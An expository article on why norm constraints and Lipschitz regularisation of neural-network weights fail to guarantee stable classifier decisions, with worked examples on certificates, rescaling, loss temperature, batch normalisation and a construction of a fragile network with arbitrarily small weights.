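# Why norm constraints and Lipschitz regularisation of neural-network weights fail to remove adversarial instability

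## Scores, thresholds and the Lipschitz constant of a network

Adversarial instability is the tendency of a trained classifier to change its decision when someone makes a very small, carefully chosen change to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found it in every image-recognition network they studied. For each sample, they could construct an altered image that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. Some remedies limit how strongly a network can respond to its input. Norm constraints keep the weights small, and Lipschitz regularisation caps the rate at which the output can change. These methods make the output smoother, but they do not by themselves make the decisions stable, because a classifier makes each decision by applying a threshold to a continuous score.

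### Score, decision and robust radius

Take a classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs are pairs of numbers x = (x₁, x₂). Let its score function be

f(x) = 12x₁ + 5x₂ − 14.4.

The thresholded decision is the sign of this score. At the input (1, 1) the score is 2.6, so the decision is +1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision changes from one class to the other. In this example, it is the straight line where the score equals zero.

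An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the decision. Starting from (1, 1), the most efficient one points in the direction (−12, −5), along which the score falls fastest, and it reaches the boundary after a distance of exactly 0.2. This distance from an input to the nearest point with a different decision is the input's robust radius. A step of the same length in the direction (5, −12) leaves the score at 2.6. Direction matters as much as size, which is why a network can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail under a much smaller change that someone has chosen. (Distances here are ordinary Euclidean distances. Some authors instead measure a perturbation by the largest change to any single coordinate.)

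With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. The score margin is then the gap between the two highest scores. With two classes, it is |f(x)|, the distance of the score from its threshold.

The robust radius is easy to calculate by hand for the straight-line example, but usually infeasible to compute for a deep network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, recall that even deciding whether some perturbation below a given size changes the decision is NP-complete for common networks, so exact methods are too slow at any interesting scale. In practice, researchers instead compute a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. A certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable within that radius, so a network can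 have one even at an input it confidently misclassifies. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius.

### The Lipschitz constant and the two-line certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a score function is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It measures the worst-case gain, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. The constant is global if the inequality covers all inputs, and local if it covers only pairs within some region, such as a small ball around a data point. For a differentiable score on a convex domain, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, L equals the largest length that the gradient attains. In the example the gradient is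 (12, 5) everywhere, with length 13, so L = 13.

Only the score can have a finite Lipschitz constant. The decision jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary, a change of 2, however close together the two inputs are. For two inputs a millionth apart on opposite sides of the boundary, the ratio of output change to input distance is two million, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Lipschitz functions are continuous, so a classifier that outputs more than one class cannot be Lipschitz on a continuous input space. As Brau and colleagues note, "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with a Lipschitz score. The distinction matters because a regulariser smooths the score, while an attacker only needs to change the decision.

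A limit on the score does still yield a guarantee about the decision. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and that the perturbation δ is shorter than |f(x)|/L. Then:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖ < |f(x)|,

so f(x + δ) has the same sign as f(x), and the decision is unchanged.

Petersen and Zech (2025) give essentially this proof in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. In the example the certificate is 2.6/13 = 0.2, which is the true robust radius. Hein and Andriushchenko show in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this kind of bound is exact for linear classifiers. For a curved score it usually underestimates the true robust radius, because the score rarely falls at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. With several classes and Euclidean distance, the certificate becomes the score margin divided by √2 · L. The factor √2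 appears because a change of length r in the vector of scores can alter the difference between two of its entries by at most √2 · r.

The certificate is a fraction. A limit on L controls the denominator and leaves the numerator, the score margin, free. A second score function with L = 0.1 is 130 times smoother than the one in the example, but if its score at some input is 0.001, the certificate there is only 0.01, a twentieth of the earlier value. Nothing in the constraint on L rules this out. Brau and colleagues make the same point about networks with a constant of at most 1: if training ignores the margin, such a network may give certificates that are correct but close to zero. (Training methods that enlarge the margin exist, and they turn out to matter.)

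The opposite mistake is to trust a large margin when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The ordinary network had a score margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. This is a single image, but it shows that a network with a much larger margin can be less stable.

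### Score margin and class separation

The score margin differs from class separation, which is the smallest distance in input space between data points of different classes. Class separation is a property of the data, measured in input units, while the score margin is a property of a particular network, measured in the units of its score. Even when two classes are far apart, a badly placed decision boundary can run very close to one of them.

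Class separation determines how much stability is possible. If two points of different classes lie a distance s apart, the boundary of any classifier that gets both right must cross the segment between them, so their robust radii cannot both exceed s/2. Petersen and Zech prove that a network can reach this limit. For any finite training set that contains both classes and has no conflicting labels, there is a network that classifies every point correctly and has no adversarial example within half the class separation. For m points with d coordinates each, its depth grows like log m and its width like d · m. The theorem does not show that ordinary training finds such a network.

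Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, make a similar assumption, that points of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, where ε is the size of the attack. They argue that this should hold whenever the attack is too small to change the label a person would give, and they cite measurements on real image datasets in support. On this view, the data allow a stable score, so adversarial instability is a failure of the trained score.

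### From single layers to a whole network

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W. It is also the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer, because the added vector cancels when we subtract one output from another. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1.

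When one function feeds into another, their worst-case gains multiply at most. This gives the layer-wise bound:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

In a small example network, the first layer computes two hidden values, h₁ = max(0, 4x₁) and h₂ = max(0, 1.25x₂), and the output is 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 14.4. For positive inputs, this output equals the score in the earlier example. The first weight matrix has singular values 4 and 1.25, so its spectral norm is 4. The second is the single row (3, 4), with spectral norm 5. The layer-wise bound is therefore 4 × 5 = 20, while the true global constant is still 13. The two differ because the first layer stretches x₁ more than x₂, while the second gives more weight to h₂, which comes from x₂. At the input (1, 1), the layer-wise bound certifies a radius of 2.6/20 = 0.13 instead of the true 0.2. The gap can be far larger in deep networks.

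In the same network, a local constant can certify a larger radius than the global one. Where x₁ is negative, the first hidden value h₁ is zero and the score has a local constant of 5. At the input (−1, 4) the score is 5.6, so the global constant certifies a radius of 5.6/13, about 0.43. The local constant certifies a radius of 1, the distance within which h₁ stays at zero. The true robust radius is 1.12. More generally, Hein and Andriushchenko say that an ideal robust classifier has a nearly flat score around the data and sharp transitions between the classes, so its global constant reflects only the transitions. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

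Szegedy and colleagues brought the layer-wise bound into the study of adversarial examples. They derived it for ReLU, pooling and normalisation layers and computed it for AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier. The upper bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. With that value for L, a gap of 10 between the two highest class scores would certify a radius of roughly nine millionths.

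Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not automatically mean that adversarial examples exist, since a bound may be loose. They added that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear", but a small bound rules out adversarial perturbations only up to a size that also depends on the score margin. For any positive bound on L fixed in advance, however small, the certificate fails to cover a perturbation of a given size if the input's margin is small enough. They also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, hoping to lower the error on new data, but ran no experiment with the penalty.

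### How the constraints act on the weights

The methods that followed differ mainly in which singular values they change. Weight decay, the oldest, adds the sum of all squared weights to the training loss. For a matrix, this sum equals the sum of its squared singular values, and the resulting gradient step shrinks every singular value by the same proportion. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, objected that a matrix which shrinks in all directions may lose important information about the input. Their penalty adds only the squared spectral norm of each layer. Its gradient is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding output and input directions, so the step does not change the other singular values. They found these directions with little computation by using the power method,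 which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix W and then by its transpose until the vector aligns with v₁. One round per training step was enough in their experiments.

A penalty is traded off against the rest of the loss, so it guarantees no particular value. Singular value clipping imposes a hard limit by computing all the singular values of a layer and lowering any above a chosen cap to that cap. This is difficult for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position of an image and so correspond to an enormous matrix with many repeated entries. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found that a Fourier transform breaks this matrix into many small ones, one per frequency, whose singular values together are those of the layer. The result is exact if the image wraps around at its edges, a standard simplification.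 For an n × n image with m channels, the number of operations falls from the order of n⁶m³ to n²m²(m + log n), which makes clipping practical.

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) used a simpler hard limit. After each training step, they rescale any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a cap λ so that its norm equals λ, which shrinks all its singular values by the same factor. A network of d layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ^d, so even a cap of 2 allows a constant of up to 1,024 over ten layers. They also criticised the spectral penalty for adding the layers' norms when the bound depends on their product.

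Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed at the value 1 for every singular value. Their penalty is (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, and it is zero when W is orthogonal, that is, when W preserves all lengths. After each ordinary training step they apply the correction

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which turns each singular value σ into σ + βσ(1 − σ²). Values above 1 fall, and values between 0 and 1 rise. The rise is the distinctive part, since it keeps the layer from losing directions of the input. They apply the correction only to hidden layers and leave the last layer to weight decay, which then controls the constant of the network as a whole. Because they take one small correction per step, the matrices end up only close to orthogonal.

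Later methods make the weight matrix exactly orthogonal, up to rounding. One trains a free matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ, as the weight matrix. Another builds the constraint into the optimiser, so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Both give each layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 throughout training, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Standard attention layers, the core of modern language models, are an exception because they have no finite global constant, as Brau and colleagues explain.

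The first layer of the small network above, with singular values 4 and 1.25, shows how the penalties and hard limits differ. Each penalty takes one step of strength 0.1 (0.01 for the Parseval correction), and each hard limit uses a cap of 2.

| Constraint | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3.6 and 1.125 |
| Spectral penalty | 3.6 and 1.25 |
| Singular value clipping | 2 and 1.25 |
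| Rescaling the whole matrix | 2 and 0.625 |
| Parseval correction | 3.4 and 1.243, moving towards 1 and 1 |
| Orthogonal by construction | 1 and 1 |

Every entry in the table describes a weight matrix, and none of the methods measures the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. Most of the inventors had goals other than adversarial robustness. Yoshida and Miyato, Sedghi and colleagues, and Gouk and colleagues judged their methods chiefly by accuracy on ordinary test data. Of these methods, only Parseval networks were designed specifically to resist adversarial perturbations.

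### The reasoning that links small norms to stable decisions

Cisse and colleagues supported that aim with an inequality. If an attacker may move each input by up to ε, the expected loss under attack exceeds the ordinary expected loss by at most λΛε, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function and Λ that of the network. Reducing Λ lowers the maximum gap between the two losses, but the bound also includes the ordinary loss, which can rise as Λ falls. For example, a network that gives both classes the same score everywhere has Λ = 0 and no gap, but it is useless as a classifier. The ordinary loss has the same role in this bound as the score margin has in the certificate.

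The broader argument became common, and Liang and Huang spell out its steps. It holds that small layer norms give a small global Lipschitz constant, which gives small local constants around the data. The score therefore changes little near a data point, and the decision stays the same. The first two steps are sound as inequalities, because the product of the norms limits the global constant and the global constant limits every local one. But the converses can fail. A network with large layer norms may have a small constant, and one with a large global constant may be almost flat near the data, so a norm penalty can also exclude networks whose decisions would have been stable. The last step, from a stable score to a stable decision, holds only if the score starts far enough from its threshold. Each step therefore needs its own test, and the last is the easiest to break, because multiplying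 the score by a small number is enough.

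## Rescaling a network keeps its decisions and shrinks its Lipschitz constant

If a network's score function g has a finite Lipschitz constant L > 0, the rescaled score f = g/L has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing by a positive number changes neither the sign of a score nor the order of several class scores, so f makes the same decision as g at every input. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy, the same decision boundary and the same robust radius at every point, and the same adversarial perturbations work on both. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, used this argument to defend 1-Lipschitz networks against the common belief that they are too restricted to classify well. The argument also shows that the constraint alone does not ensure robustness, since any fragile classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can be rescaled to satisfy it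 and remain just as fragile.

### Rescaling through the weights

Norm penalties act on weight matrices and not on the finished score, but the weights of a ReLU network allow the same manoeuvre. Multiply every weight matrix by a positive number c, and multiply the added vector of layer l, its bias, by c^l. A positive factor passes straight through ReLU, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). If the output h of layer l − 1 has already shrunk by a factor of c^(l−1), then layer l computes

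cW · c^(l−1)h + c^l b = c^l (Wh + b),

and its own output shrinks by c^l. After K layers the score is c^K times its old value. With ten layers and c = 0.5, every spectral norm falls by half, while the score and its Lipschitz constant fall by a factor of 1,024.

The small network from the earlier example had hidden values max(0, 4x₁) and max(0, 1.25x₂) and the output 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 14.4. With c = 0.1 the hidden values become max(0, 0.4x₁) and max(0, 0.125x₂), and the output becomes 0.3h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 0.144. The score at (1, 1) is now 0.026 instead of 2.6, and the Lipschitz constant is 0.13 instead of 13. The layer-wise bound has dropped from 20 to 0.2, and the weight-decay penalty is a hundredth of what it was. The decision boundary is still exactly 0.2 away. (The biases do need their own powers of c. If the output bias had stayed at −14.4, the score at (1, 1) would be about −14.2 and the decision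 would change.)

Since c can be arbitrarily small, any ReLU network can be rescaled to satisfy any positive cap on the layer norms without changing its decisions. Shrinking one layer is often enough. The layer-wise bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so dividing the last layer's weights and biases by that number would reduce the product to 1 without changing any decision. A gap of 10 between the two highest scores would become about 0.000013. Requiring orthogonal weight matrices prevents uniform shrinking, because all their singular values must equal 1. But Parseval networks keep only the hidden layers close to orthogonal, so their last layer can still shrink the scores.

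### Any decision boundary can have a 1-Lipschitz score

Béthune and colleagues also proved a result that starts from a decision rule instead of a trained network. Suppose the rule assigns every input in a closed and bounded set to one of two classes, and the inputs of each class form a closed set. The classes are then separated by a gap, which may be extremely small. Under these conditions, there is a 1-Lipschitz score whose sign agrees with the rule at every input in the set.

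The proof takes the boundary to be all points equally far from the two classes, and defines the score f(x) as the distance from x to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A step of length r changes this signed distance by at most r, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value of f is the distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. In the linear example, dividing the score by 13 gives exactly this signed distance. The constraint therefore limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. As an illustration, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a curve with an almost fractal outline.

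A second experiment tested the theorem on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with all the labels replaced by random ones so that a network could succeed only by memorising individual pictures. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units reached 99.96% accuracy on the training pictures and 1% on new pictures, which is no better than guessing.

They trained this network with two different loss functions. Both versions had a computed upper bound of 1.002 on the Lipschitz constant and an accuracy of at least 99.8% on the training pictures, but their robustness guarantees were very different. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, certified robust accuracy on these pictures was 38.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With a loss that explicitly rewards a score margin, it was 91%. At twice that radius, the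 figures were 2.1% and 19%. Both networks had memorised the training pictures, and on new pictures their certified robust accuracy was zero.

### Cross-entropy has a fixed scale

Rescaling proves that fragile networks exist under every norm constraint. It does not prove that training under a constraint finds one of them, because the training loss, unlike the decision, depends on the scale of the score. With two classes and a label y of +1 or −1, the cross-entropy at an input x is

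log(1 + exp(−y · f(x))).

If the correct label at (1, 1) is +1, the original example network has a loss of 0.07 there. The scaled-down network has a loss of 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a network that outputs zero everywhere. When a constraint rules out large scores, training has to reduce the loss in some other way, such as moving the boundary away from the data. A norm penalty can therefore change which decisions the network learns, even though it excludes no set of decisions in principle.

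Without a constraint, scaling up a network can lower its cross-entropy loss without changing its decisions. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the loss on a training set with both classes tends to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant tends to infinity. This is because the score must rise without limit at a point of one class and fall without limit at a point of the other, while the distance between the two points stays fixed. In the simplest case, one data point is at −1, another is at +1, and the score is f(x) = Wx. For every positive W, the decision boundary is at zero, as far from both points as possible, but the loss keeps falling as W grows.

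They observed similar growth in a small convolutional network trained on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. Over 25 passes through the data, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold while accuracy on held-out digits stayed around 99%. A large Lipschitz constant may reflect a long training run more than a badly placed decision boundary, and a penalty that stops the growth may change little except the network's scale.

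How much a constraint matters depends on a parameter that most training software sets to 1 by default. The temperature τ multiplies the score inside the loss:

log(1 + exp(−y · τ · f(x))).

A 1-Lipschitz score f with temperature τ has exactly the same loss as the score τf, whose constant is at most τ, with temperature 1. Lowering the temperature and tightening the cap on L are therefore the same intervention. (Brau and colleagues use the opposite convention and divide the score by their temperature, so a high value there corresponds to a low τ here.)

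When τ is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ · y · f(x)/2. Minimising it means maximising the average of y · f(x), which is positive when the score f(x) gives the right decision and negative when it gives the wrong one. A large margin at one point can then outweigh a mistake at another. Béthune and colleagues give an example with 20 points of each class alternating along a line. Because the classes do not overlap, a 1-Lipschitz score can separate them perfectly, but none that maximises this average classifies more than 52.5% of the points correctly.

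As τ grows, the loss penalises mistakes more heavily and the network fits the training labels more closely. But a tiny margin is enough to make the loss almost vanish. At τ = 256, the value used for the random labels, a correct prediction with a margin of 0.02 in a two-class problem has a loss of only 0.006. A 1-Lipschitz score needs a margin seven times as large to certify a radius of 36/255, and the gradient that should push the boundary outwards almost disappears before the margin gets that large.

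Béthune and colleagues measured the whole range on CIFAR-10 by training the same 1-Lipschitz architecture at different temperatures. The attack in the table uses the gradient to search for an adversarial perturbation of the stated size.

| τ | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% |
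| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% |

Every network in the table obeys the same Lipschitz constraint, yet certified robust accuracy at the larger radius ranges from 2% to almost 30%. Part of that spread comes from the certificates rather than the decisions. At τ = 8, the network withstood the attack on many pictures that its certificate did not cover. An attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two columns. Lowering the temperature, or equivalently tightening the cap, enlarges the guaranteed radii but reduces accuracy from 63% to 41%. Béthune and colleagues blame the default τ = 1 for part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With better-chosen loss parameters and some data augmentation, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

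### Scale can move between layers

A penalty on the weights may also fail to control even the scale of the score. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged. In the example network, the squared weights of the two layers sum to 17.6 and 25, so the weight-decay penalty is 42.6. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the second by 10 raises the penalty to about 1,756, although the score is the same at every input.

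Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked out what weight decay limits once training has exploited this freedom. Let N₁, …, N_K be the layer norms, where each N² is the sum of that layer's squared weights. Among all the ways to distribute the scale over K layers, the smallest possible penalty is

K · (N₁² · N₂² · … · N_K²)^(1/K),

and the network reaches it when all layers have the same norm. The penalty thus depends on the product of the norms, but only through its K-th root. Suppose that one layer doubles its weights, which doubles the product. After rebalancing, the overall norm of the weights rises by a factor of only 2^(1/K), or 7% in a ten-layer network. The deeper the network, the less weight decay charges for an increase in its gain.

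Liu and colleagues proposed penalising the product itself, together with a term that makes each layer's weights sparse. In one test on CIFAR-10 with the image network VGG16, this raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 13.1% to 16.2%. Scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves their penalty unchanged, but shrinking the whole network still lowers it.

### Normalisation can cancel the scale of the weights

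In networks with batch normalisation, the size of many weights has no effect on the function the network computes. Batch normalisation takes the weighted sum w · x that a unit computes, subtracts its mean over a batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed. If w doubles, the weighted sum, its mean and its standard deviation all double, so the quotient stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

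Consider a unit with a single input whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The gain of this unit is 2γ, whether its weight is 10 or 0.001. If the standard deviation of the input is 0.01, the gain is 100γ, again for any positive weight. More generally, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning*, write the weight that a batch-normalised unit effectively applies as

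γw / √(wΣwᵀ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs. The length of w cancels, and only its direction counts. A Lipschitz bound for such a network has to use these effective weights, and a cap on the norm of w alone does not limit the unit's gain.

Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded from this, in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, that weight decay (L2 regularisation) makes the weights small but does not make the function simpler, since training can shrink w without changing any output. The same holds for weight normalisation, which divides w by its own length, and for layer normalisation, which takes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer. The multipliers γ in the last normalised layer are an exception, because no later normalisation cancels them. Transformers can have the same redundancy. In attention layers that normalise their queries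 and keys, weight decay changes the length of the corresponding weight matrices but has no direct effect on their direction (*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, 2026).

Weight decay still affects such networks by changing how fast they learn. If w shrinks by half, the gradient with respect to w doubles, so each training step turns the direction of w four times as far. Van Laarhoven defined an effective learning rate as the nominal rate divided by the squared length of w. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that without weight decay this effective rate dropped tenfold during the first 50 passes through the data, while with weight decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. This difference accounted for nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new data. Changing the learning speed may produce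 a different classifier, but it doesn't limit the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

Weight decay may even shrink weights most in the layers where this limits the function least. In experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), it shrank the weight norms of two normalised layers far more than that of the unnormalised output layer.

Sun and colleagues suggest instead that growing weights amplify attacks and that weight decay helps by restraining them. The weights grow because the length of w does not affect the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w and each plain gradient step makes w slightly longer. But the length cancels in their own formula for the effective weight, which is evidence against a direct effect of this kind. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 60.0% with batch normalisation, but lowered it from 50.3%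 to 46.9% with weight normalisation.

Normalisation appears to matter more. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a network trained on photographs of house numbers with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut accuracy under a gradient attack from 27% to 10%. In other experiments, they removed batch normalisation and added weight decay, and vulnerability no longer increased with the number of input coordinates. So a norm penalty can make a difference when nothing in the network cancels the scale of the weights.

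### The ratio of score margin to Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the score by a positive number a multiplies both the score margin and the Lipschitz constant by a. Their ratio does not change:

(a · margin) / (a · L) = margin / L.

The ratio of the margin to L is a distance in input space, as a bound on the robust radius must be, because the margin is in units of score and L is in units of score per unit of input distance. Moving scale between layers does not change the ratio either, nor does changing the length of a weight vector when normalisation cancels that length, because neither operation changes the function. Some loss functions are designed to enlarge the ratio by raising the margin relative to L.

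With more than two classes, adding the same function to every class score leaves all decisions unchanged but may increase L, so even the ratio can change. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound avoids this problem by using the gradient of the difference between two class scores, where any common term cancels.

On the same picture, Brau and colleagues found a larger margin for an ordinary ResNet-56 than for a 1-Lipschitz network, but the ResNet's margin would be the smaller one if its scores were rescaled to make it 1-Lipschitz too. The ResNet loses its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or about 103. Dividing its scores by that constant would leave a margin of at most 0.10, less than a third of the 1-Lipschitz network's 0.34.

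### Smooth probabilities and a forced choice

Many classifiers convert their scores to probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes, the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). Its slope with respect to the score f(x) is at most 1/4, so the probability's Lipschitz constant is at most a quarter of the score's.

At (1, 1), the original example network assigns class +1 a probability of 93%, and the rescaled network assigns it 50.6%. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.4, twice the robust radius, lowers these probabilities to 7% and 49.4%. The rescaled network's probability changes by little more than one percentage point, so its output is smooth in the way a Lipschitz constraint requires. But the predicted class still changes at the same distance, 0.2, in both networks.

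Béthune and colleagues also analyse a classifier that can abstain. It answers +1 if the score is at least m, −1 if the score is at most −m, and otherwise gives no answer. Any two inputs that receive opposite answers are then at least 2m/L apart. A very small perturbation may still turn an answer into an abstention, but reversing the answer takes a larger one. This guarantee also depends on the scale of the score. With m = 0.01, inputs with opposite answers are at least 0.15 apart for the shrunken network but may be as little as 0.0015 apart for the original, although both networks have the same decision boundary.

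## A network with arbitrarily small weights that fails at almost half its data

Rescaling can give a fragile network small weights, but it needs a fragile network to start from. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs one that classifies all its training and test data correctly and whose weights can be arbitrarily small. There is a gap between the two classes, yet almost any small perturbation changes the network's decision on one of them, which makes up about half of the data. A second network with the same weights but different biases does not have this weakness.

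### Two classes on a sphere

The inputs lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions. Class 1 consists of the 2^n vertices of a cube centred at the origin, where each coordinate of a vertex is either 1/√n or −1/√n. Each vertex has probability 1/2^(n+1), so class 1 has total probability 1/2.

The other half belongs to class 0 and lies on the parts of the sphere that stick out of a larger cube, whose faces are at distance (1 + ε)/√n from the origin. The value of ε can be anything between 0 and √n − 1, since a larger ε would put the whole sphere inside the cube. Class 0 can be distributed over these parts in any way, so the construction gives an uncountable family of data distributions.

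Every point of class 0 has at least one coordinate larger than (1 + ε)/√n in absolute value, while the coordinates of a vertex are at most 1/√n in absolute value. The classes are therefore separated by at least ε/√n.

With n = 2, the cube is a square with corners at (±0.707, ±0.707). If ε = 0.2, class 0 lies on the four arcs of the unit circle where one coordinate exceeds 0.849 in absolute value. These arcs are centred on (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

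### A network that tests the faces of the cube

The network has one hidden layer with two units for each coordinate, one for each of the 2n faces of the smaller cube. With ReLU, the units for coordinate i compute max(0, xᵢ − 1/√n) and max(0, −xᵢ − 1/√n). Each is zero unless the input lies beyond its face. The output layer adds them all with weight −1, which gives the score

f(x) = −[max(0, |x₁| − 1/√n) + … + max(0, |xₙ| − 1/√n)].

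The score is zero throughout the cube, including its surface, and negative outside. The network assigns class 1 if the score is at least zero and class 0 otherwise. All the vertices belong to the cube and all points of class 0 lie outside it, so the network classifies all data from this distribution correctly.

The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues extends beyond this small ReLU network to any architecture with at least 2n units in the first hidden layer, whatever the number and width of the later layers. The activation function must be continuous, constant up to some point and strictly increasing from there on, which excludes sigmoid functions.

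### Almost every direction leaves the cube

At the corner (0.707, 0.707) of the square, the perturbation (−0.01, −0.02) moves the point into the square, so the score stays at zero and the decision does not change. The perturbation (0.01, −0.02) moves the point across the right-hand side, so the score falls to −0.01 and the decision changes to class 0. The point stays in the square only if both coordinates decrease, which happens for a quarter of all directions. A random small perturbation therefore changes the decision with probability 3/4.

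In n dimensions, a perturbation of the vertex stays in the cube only if it moves all n coordinates inwards. The signs of the coordinate changes divide a small ball around the vertex into 2^n parts of equal volume, only one of which lies in the cube. A random perturbation from the ball therefore changes the decision with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n). For n = 10, this is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

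Bastounis and colleagues consider perturbations shorter than ε/(2√n), half the guaranteed class separation, so the altered input is still closer to its own vertex than to any point of class 0. Arbitrarily short perturbations can change the classification because each vertex lies on the decision boundary and so has a robust radius of zero.

Many vertices also share the same adversarial perturbations. A random perturbation leaves the decision at a given vertex unchanged with probability at most 2^(−n), so it changes the decision at all m data points with probability at least 1 − m/2^n. A perturbation with no zero coordinate can leave the decision unchanged at only one vertex, the one where it points inwards in every coordinate. With n = 10, such a perturbation changes the decision at 1,023 or more of the 1,024 vertices.

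The last step is to count how many points in a finite data set are vertices. Let M be the number of training and test points together. Each belongs to class 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

P(share of class 1 < 1/2 − q) ≤ exp(−2q²M)

for any q between 0 and 1/2. With M = 10,000 and q = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0003, so there are almost certainly at least 4,800 vertices in the data.

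This proves the first part of the theorem. With probability 1, the architecture contains a network with zero loss on the training and test data. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M), this network is unstable at at least (1/2 − q)M of the points, rounded down. At each of them, a random perturbation of any length below ε/(2√n) changes the decision with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n). The points of class 0 are unaffected because they all lie more than ε/√n from the cube.

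### Shrinking the weights

Bastounis and colleagues then multiply the input of every hidden unit by a small positive number β. The first-layer weights become β and −β, and the first-layer biases become −β/√n. This multiplies the score by β, so every decision stays the same. Their formula keeps the output weights at −1, but multiplying these by a small positive factor would shrink them too, again without changing any decision.

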